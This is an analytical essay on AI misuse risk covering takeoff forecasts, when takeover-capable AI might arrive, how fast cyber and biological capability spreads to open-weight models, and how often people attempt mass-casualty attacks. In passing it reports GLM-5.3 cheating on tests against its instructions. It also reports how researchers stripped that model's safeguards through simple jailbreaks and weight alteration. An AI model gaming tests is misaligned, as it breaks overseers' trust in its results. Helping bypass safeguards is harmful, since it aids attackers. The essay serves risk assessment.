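Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at 25 times the speed and less than one month at 250 times, and the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during that research. The whole takeoff lasts about a year, but the uncertainty is huge. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and estimates of how long humans alone would need for the last step range from 2.4 years to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Its median of one year is probably best read as an example of what a strong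 feedback loop would do.

They replaced it in December 2025 with a model that has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, once AI has fully automated the research, it improves itself. The model includes growth in computing power and predicts much weaker feedback. In its median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the earlier forecast each took about 30% less time. In 38% of simulations, the doublings still get faster.

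With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also shifted his estimate towards faster takeoffs, and he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when coding will be automated.

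### The 2026 updates and a slower panel

The AI Futures Project defines an *automated coder* as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had raised their estimates of how fast AI was learning to handle longer programming tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

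By August they had a second method, which relies on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's simple version assumes that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder has arrived once programmers work at twenty times normal speed. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives the spring of 2028, close to the earlier estimate. If AI speeds programmers up by only 4% today, roughly the lowest figure he thinks possible, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

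The AI Futures Project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The August revision also slowed takeoff somewhat, because developers must train new models before they benefit from better software.

These forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Pauses by companies or governments, such as the AI Futures Project's own proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, would push the dates later.

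The Forecasting Research Institute got a much slower forecast when it surveyed AI experts and *superforecasters* (generalists with strong forecasting records) in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

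The panel's forecast may be too slow, because the institute itself has concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks do not show how long the hardest parts of many jobs will take to automate, so a date in the 2040s remains possible.

### From automation to takeover

These models estimate the timing of superintelligence or the automation of work. None of them measures the interval, which ends when some AI can overpower every other actor. Davidson notes that his framework cannot directly predict milestones such as superhuman persuasion or an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned.

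He thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could "very likely" disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. He also expects AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it has that power. Takeover capability would then come late in takeoff, somewhere between 85% and full automation.

The interval lengths below are based on the assumption that takeover-capable AI arrives at the same time as superintelligence. It could easily arrive earlier or later. An AI with exceptional skill at hacking or military planning might be able to take over while still worse than people at many jobs. A superintelligence might be unable to take over at first because it has rivals of similar ability or needs factories and robots that take years to build. If ten companies had equally capable systems, perhaps none of them could overpower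 the other nine.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the April update, Lifland gives a median of about two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of about ten. Adding two years to his April median for the coder would give too early a median date for superintelligence (mid-2032), because both distributions have long tails on the late side. In the interview, for example, his median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything were three years apart, although his median time between them was only 1.25 years.

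A better estimate starts from his median for expert-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts this at January 2035, and the April update moved it about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2033. In the interview, his median for superintelligence was about a year later than this one. If that gap still holds, his median for superintelligence is now about mid-2034.

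| Case | How the end date is calculated | Takeover-capable AI | Biology, from July 2025 | Cyber, from September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Kokotajlo's coder median, mid-2028, plus the 1-year takeoff of *AI 2027* | mid-2029 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Middle | Lifland's expert-level median, mid-2033, plus 1 year | mid-2034 | 9 years | 8 years |
| Slow takeoff | Lifland's coder median, mid-2030, plus his 80th-percentile takeoff of 10 years | mid-2040 | 15 years | 14 years |
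| Late AGI | The expert panel's median, taken as mid-2050, plus 1 year | mid-2051 | 26 years | 25 years |

The extra year in the last case is Davidson's upper guess for the time between AGI and superintelligence, though he expects less than a year. Only the middle case estimates anyone's median. The fast and slow cases combine several forecasts, and nobody has assigned a probability to either combination. Davidson's updated model would give an interval of roughly four to seven years for biology.

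The interval is long in the last two cases for different reasons. In the slow-takeoff case, AI that can automate coding exists for ten years without becoming superintelligent, and people have access to very capable AI throughout. In the late-AGI case, takeoff might be quick, but harmful capability in biology and hacking arrives decades before general competence. Developers in 2040 would still have to deal with misuse, but they might be able to do little about takeover risk because they could not yet study anything close to a system capable of takeover.

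Which takeoff case is right matters much less if defences improve faster than the number of holders grows. In the earlier illustration, the hazard starts at 1% a year and the number of holders grows at 50% a year. If defences improve at only 30%, the chance of a catastrophe over the biological interval is 6% in the fast case, 22% in the middle case and 61% in the slow-takeoff case, and a catastrophe is practically certain in the late-AGI case. If defences improve at 70%, the chance ranges only from 2.7% to 4.9% across the cases.

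### Different dangers, different intervals

The interval also varies by type of danger, because dangerous capabilities arrive at different times. AI reached OpenAI's biology threshold about fourteen months before its cyber threshold. By June 2026, AI had not reached Anthropic's threshold for help with novel biological weapons. If it reaches that threshold in mid-2028, takeover-capable AI follows one year later in the fast case and 23 years later in the late-AGI case.

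Within a single domain, the danger also grows after the first threshold is crossed. Cyber capability went from High to Critical in seven months. A long biological interval that starts in 2025 might consist of a few years in which AI helps novices with known pathogens, followed by many more in which it helps skilled people with new ones. The formula does not capture such a jump because its starting hazard is constant.

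### If takeover-capable AI does not end misuse

The interval ends by definition when takeover-capable AI arrives, but the danger of misuse may well continue. For it to end, the new AI would have to prevent attacks, and its controller would have to want it to. A government that could overpower everyone else might refuse to search private computers for copies of old models. Several such powers might fail to agree on who should police them. Lifland thinks a set of governments and companies might control the future instead of one actor. Ending misuse would then require an agreement between them.

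The danger could last longer even if everyone agreed. Davidson distinguishes the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects on the world. He guesses that aligned AI would take about ten years to go from being used in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because people, regulation and existing institutions would slow its adoption. Protections that have to be built and approved, such as vaccines and air filters, would face the same delays.

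He is not confident about this, and a superintelligence that people trusted might avoid many of the delays. A misaligned one could ignore them all, but then misuse would end because humans had lost control. If protection against misuse took ten years to install after takeover-capable AI arrived, people would be exposed to biological misuse for about fourteen years in the fast case instead of four.

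## How quickly dangerous capability spreads from the leading labs

The length of the interval matters most if many people can use dangerous AI for most of it. How soon they can use it depends on the *diffusion lag*, the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in a model open to all. Recent estimates put the lag for hacking at about four to seven months. There are far fewer measurements for biology.

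### How the number of holders grows

Dangerous capability spreads fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can copy it to private systems that nobody watches. The number of holders therefore jumps with each such release, whereas the earlier formulas assumed steady growth.

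Developers who start behind can partly catch up through distillation, which means training on a better model's outputs and requires only a customer's access to that model. But they can't copy abilities that safeguards keep out of those outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a reason why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes the accusation is true.

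Blocking distillation would probably slow the spread without stopping it. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Yet it beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. Copying alone could hardly produce that result. Z.ai also trained its later GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

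The cost of using a given capability is also falling, in some cases extremely fast. UK AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Released later by | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | $0.28 |

The price of the same work fell by 60% in one pair and by 98% in the other. Two pairs can't give a reliable yearly rate, and the comparison uses the developers' advertised prices on tasks easy enough for both models. Open models are not always cheaper. In a November test reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $9.54 with the cheapest closed model and $10.49 with GLM-5.3. These are all costs of running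 a model. Training one to match an old capability also gets cheaper, which is why Toner thinks fixed capabilities are hard to contain.

Stealing a leading model's weights can cut the lag to almost nothing, because the thief doesn't have to wait for an open model to match it. A theft may add only one holder, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. But a thief or a careless insider could publish the weights. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Estimates of the lag don't account for theft, because testers can only compare models they know about.

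### The July 2026 estimate

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which it considered a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as attacking a website, taking apart a compiled program or breaking a cipher. A technically trained person with little security experience could do 18 of them, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5,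 which was five months older. The same pairs matched when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

The other part, called The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network. A model has to work through 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out.

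These results give the overall lag of four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The institute treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations. The test also doesn't show why a model stalls, which may be because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

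The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimates their abilities. It also warns against drawing conclusions about fields other than cyber.

The estimate is also based on past progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had ever seen. The best open model in July had only caught up with the leading models from February, so the study could not show how long open models would take to match the April ones.

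### What later tests found

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models were able to run any code they chose using 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any of them. In The Last Ones, a test with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one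 of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Two weeks adds little to a lag of several months, though it sets a precedent for longer delays.

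Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against its own Mythos Preview, which it had given to selected defenders in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working end-to-end attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Working with a researcher, it also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

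CAISI estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Two tests in November found open models even closer to closed ones. The evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises WIRED's report, says that a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. A run cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. In the other test, the Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models in the comparison.

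### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because some estimates measure the lag in months and others measure the gap in scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench. By late July the leading American models averaged 76%. A model as good as Mythos Preview would therefore have trailed them by about 19 points after only about three months. GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview in August and still be far behind the newest closed models. Z.ai's own figures fit this reading. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists ExploitBench scores of 54% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

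The lag also depends on what the tester measured. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models in overall ability, which is longer than its lag on narrow hacking tasks.

| Open model | Tester | What it measured | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
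| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by Kumari | Cyber benchmarks | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Open models tend to do better on short tasks than on long ones. On the harder of Vals's two networks, where the models had to break into one organisation through another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, but trailed it by 24 points on ExploitBench.

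Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that it ran ExploitBench in three revisions and credited the model with any capability it achieved in at least one. Under this rule, a model with a 30% chance of reaching a capability on each of three independent tries has a 66% chance of being credited with it. Z.ai's scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of testers who average their runs. Government testers' results also varied slightly, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21% in CAISI's own July report and 24% in the joint one.

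A model can also score well by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but violated its instructions in separate tests. ExploitBench uses public flaws, and a model may score higher because it read about some of them in training. A Security avoided this problem by building new targets, but it compared the open models with ordinary commercial ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Vals used a restricted model. Anthropic sells closed models and Z.ai makes open ones, so both have an interest in the results of their tests, and the government estimates probably deserve more weight.

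### The lag over a long interval

GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in September 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between January and April 2027.

That is only an extrapolation. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the future of the gap uncertain, partly because it depends on whether the companies behind the leading open models can get enough computing power and keep publishing weights. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. If the others did the same, the gap could grow to years, although models already released would remain available.

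If the lag does not grow, it gives defenders a head start for only a small part of a long interval. In the fast case above, where the cyber interval lasts three years, a lag of four to seven months covers 11 to 19% of it. In the middle case, where the interval lasts eight years, the lag covers 4 to 7%. Each later capability brings a new head start, but the earlier capabilities remain widely held for the rest of the interval.

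### From download to holder

Someone who downloads a model gains dangerous capability only if they can run it and use its help to cause great harm.

Safeguards do little to separate the two groups. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Altering the model's weights cut its refusal rate from over 90% to about 2 or 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and left its general scientific ability much the same. Other developers published altered versions within days of the launch, so users don't need to know how to make one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, without any alteration, refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help develop an exploit in ten test tasks.

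Hardware requirements exclude more people. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, and the compressed version that CAISI ran stores each in one byte, so it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory and a server with several data-centre chips. But people can rent such servers, and some cloud companies run open models for their customers. The hardware needed for a given capability also tends to shrink as smaller models catch up.

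Cost is a weak barrier to hacking. An Anthropic researcher used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two known flaws into a working attack on Chrome for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours and the researcher for 20 minutes.

However, those 20 minutes were an expert's time. The researcher chose the flaws and knew what a working attack should look like, and many people would not know this. UK AISI and CAISI likewise say Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. The skill barrier will probably weaken too, since each new generation of models does more of the work.

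Suppose, for illustration, that a million people download a model. If one in ten can run the full version, and one in fifty of those can get dangerous help from it, then 2,000 people hold the dangerous capability. Counting downloads would overstate that number by a factor of 500. In other cases it could understate the number, because one skilled group could run an unguarded copy for thousands of people who never download the model. Most holders will not want to hurt anyone, so there will be fewer likely attackers than holders.

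### Biology

Testers have tracked the lag much less closely in biology than in hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag for open models at four to eight months, based on outside data up to autumn 2025. The four-month figure comes from an index of mostly short benchmark questions, and the eight-month figure comes from the length of tasks that models can complete.

OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. If the general lag applies to biology, open models reached a similar level between November 2025 and March 2026. They may not have, because their developers may have left dangerous biology out of the training data or put less effort into biology than into programming.

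CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a confident but useless answer could score as well as a correct one. The results show that the model is poorly guarded, but not how much it would help an attacker.

There is better evidence on how much closed models help people without training. UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54% of the AI group would have. Given the general lag between closed and open models, open models as good as the ones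 in that experiment probably existed by mid-2026.

Someone with a feasible plan is still far from making a pathogen, because of the practical obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan point to. The number of downloads therefore probably overstates the number of people with dangerous capability much more in biology than in hacking.

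## How many holders would try to cause mass harm

A holder's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, *p*, is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Researchers have estimated both chances mainly for biological weapons, so most of the evidence here is about biology rather than hacking.

### Past attempts and the rate of trying

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which lists 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, 263 of them successful. Of 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 succeeded, and individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 such attempts. Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, suspects that the true success rates are lower, because successes are easier to observe than failures. An older count by Seth Carus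 found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one.

Obtaining a weapon falls far short of killing many people with it, and the few terrorists who wanted to commit mass murder with biological weapons chose agents that don't cause epidemics. Some might have chosen differently if they had been able to cause an epidemic. Rose Hadshar searched the case histories for such people and found about two science or engineering graduates who might have tried to start one. Righetti converts that into about 0.01 attempts a year per million such graduates.

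Plots against US presidents are better recorded, at about 0.1 a year per million Americans. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than that, but he thinks the records miss many attempts. The public record contains about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

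His central estimates for the people who could engineer a virus are 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.03 per million other science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 per million for everyone else, counting only attempts that involve at least a month of work. The first two estimates have ranges from ten times lower to ten times higher. Over a forty-year adult life, the rate of 0.03 adds up to about one graduate in a million, close to Bostrom's guess about people willing to destroy a city.

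These rates are thousands of times lower than the 0.1% a year per holder in the earlier illustration. That rate might be right for a hundred extremist groups, but it is far too high for a hundred ordinary people who have downloaded a model. At rates this low, the number of holders starts to matter only when it reaches the tens of thousands.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that had money and murderous intent but lacked the skill to make biological weapons. It tried several times to produce biological agents, including anthrax, and failed each time. Its attempt to make botulinum toxin failed plausibly because the equipment was not sterile, and its attempts at spraying also failed. The cult then gave up on biology and made sarin, a nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack killed more than a dozen people, far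 fewer than an epidemic could have.

Aum is good evidence that money, premises and scientifically trained members are not enough to make a working biological weapon. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because a patient expert adviser might have diagnosed a problem like contaminated equipment. The switch to sarin also suggests that attackers use whatever weapon they can get to work. If AI made pathogens the easier option, some people who now choose bombs or chemicals might choose pathogens instead.

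AI could also keep more would-be attackers from giving up by saving them time. Righetti estimates that roughly half give up each time the required effort doubles, so about 32% would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. If AI shortened the work from a year to three months, four times as many people would therefore persist to the end, even if nobody new tried.

### Who can be deterred

Threats of punishment deter holders who have something to lose. A state has cities and leaders that its enemies can strike. Criminals who want money need victims who can pay, and an attack that killed thousands would bring them far more police attention than a ransom demand. Most hackers who gain access to dangerous AI are probably in this group, so a large number of them might commit a great deal of theft and extortion but make relatively few attempts at mass murder.

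Large terrorist organisations are harder to deter, but they usually have supporters whom they don't want to kill. Al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Doomsday cults and people who expect to die in the attack lack this reason for restraint, and it may be weaker for lone attackers because they have fewer allies to protect.

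People who cannot be deterred can still be caught, though loners are harder to catch. In one study that Righetti cites, 26% of lone attackers revealed specific plans beforehand. Another found that the average lone attacker went 1,900 days between the first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 for terrorist groups. Righetti treats this finding as an upper bound on how easily people avoid detection, because nobody knows how much illegal activity took place in those 1,900 days.

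Deterrence also requires identifying the attacker, so a state or criminal gang that expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian lists the difficulty of attribution, especially in cyber operations, among the reasons AI misuse by non-state actors is dangerous. A pathogen may be even harder to trace than malware.

Skilled insiders need little help from a chatbot. The FBI suspected one such insider, the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins, of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. AI adds most to the danger from people who have the motive but lack the training, so the extra risk depends heavily on whether AI can supply what training normally does.

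### How far AI closes the skill gap

The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found the research on this question nascent and often speculative. Language models' test scores have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have become better at the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help troubleshooting virology experiments, and that language models now sometimes beat specialists in their own fields. It also acknowledges that quiz scores are not enough to judge the risk.

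Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

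The participants worked without human guidance in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff gave participants goals but no protocols. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they finished about six days sooner. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

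Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with either a small handicap or a large benefit.

The participants' experience helps explain the weak effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and a novice has trouble spotting such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the people with AI considered it less helpful than they had in the second week, while the people without it had become more convinced that they were missing out.

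The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of their range for the core tasks is 2.62 times the internet group's rate. At that rate, about 17% of AI users would succeed, 11 percentage points more than without AI. Righetti treats a gain of 10 points on a similar but harder test as a threshold for serious concern, so the trial does not quite exclude an effect that large.

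The study also shows little about 2026 models, because GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before it ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Later models are likely to make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Users may also have become better at getting help from them, as about 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. On the other hand, a novice outside the study would face more obstacles than the participants did, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project.

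The developers' 2026 statements are more worrying, but they mostly concern people other than novices or rely on other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's June judgement on Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers, and OpenAI's High label in biology began as a precaution. UK AISI's experiment tested what non-experts could write down, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on work. There is still no good evidence that novices' hands-on work has improved as much as their written work.

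### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of expert opinion on the overall risk came before the trial. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

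In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but according to the institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

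In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about an almost identical risk after AI had passed the test. The median estimate was again 0.3%, so the 1.5% figure should not be taken as the risk since then. The panels differed, but the result suggests that passing the test is weaker evidence of danger than the first group had assumed.

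Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the novice trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the actual results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

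Righetti estimated the annual chance of an engineered epidemic by multiplying the number of people able to engineer a virus by the chance that they try and by the chance, about 20%, that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He counted only lone attackers and very small groups. His baseline is about 89,000 capable people and a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic. If AI taught laboratory skills and helped plan attacks, with no new safeguards, he estimated that the number of capable people would grow elevenfold and the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1%.

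The chance of an attack rises less than the number of capable people because most of the people who become capable are not biologists, and he thinks non-biologists try less often. His central figures imply that biologists with doctorates account for about two-thirds of expected attacks today. With AI's help, other science and engineering graduates would account for nearly two-thirds.

The table shows the total chance over ten years and over the 26 years of the late-AGI case if each annual figure stayed the same.

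| Forecast | Annual chance | 10 years | 26 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 8% |
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14% | 32% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial results | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| Righetti, lone attackers, baseline | 0.15% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Righetti, lone attackers with AI coaching | 1% | 10% | 23% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The survey figures include laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they overstate the risk of misuse, while Righetti leaves out states and large groups. The annual chance will also change over the 26 years. Even so, the 1% annual hazard in the earlier illustrations is towards the high end of these forecasters' estimates, and the rate of nearly 10% a year from 100 holders at 0.1% each is well above that range.

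The experts in the first survey thought that safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if the leading models had closed weights, AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The closed-weights condition already looks hard to meet, because capable open models are a few months behind the closed ones. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with better safeguards than today's.

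### Few attackers or no ceiling on the damage

Sceptics can point to the small number of past attempts, the failure of a rich cult, and a trial in which AI did not help novices finish. The trial also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which emphasises physical obstacles. Righetti himself puts the baseline risk from lone attackers at about 2,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than many other public health problems cause.

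Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, who fears that many people may want to kill millions and that, if given an easy way, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The article notes that evidence for such warnings is limited, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened.

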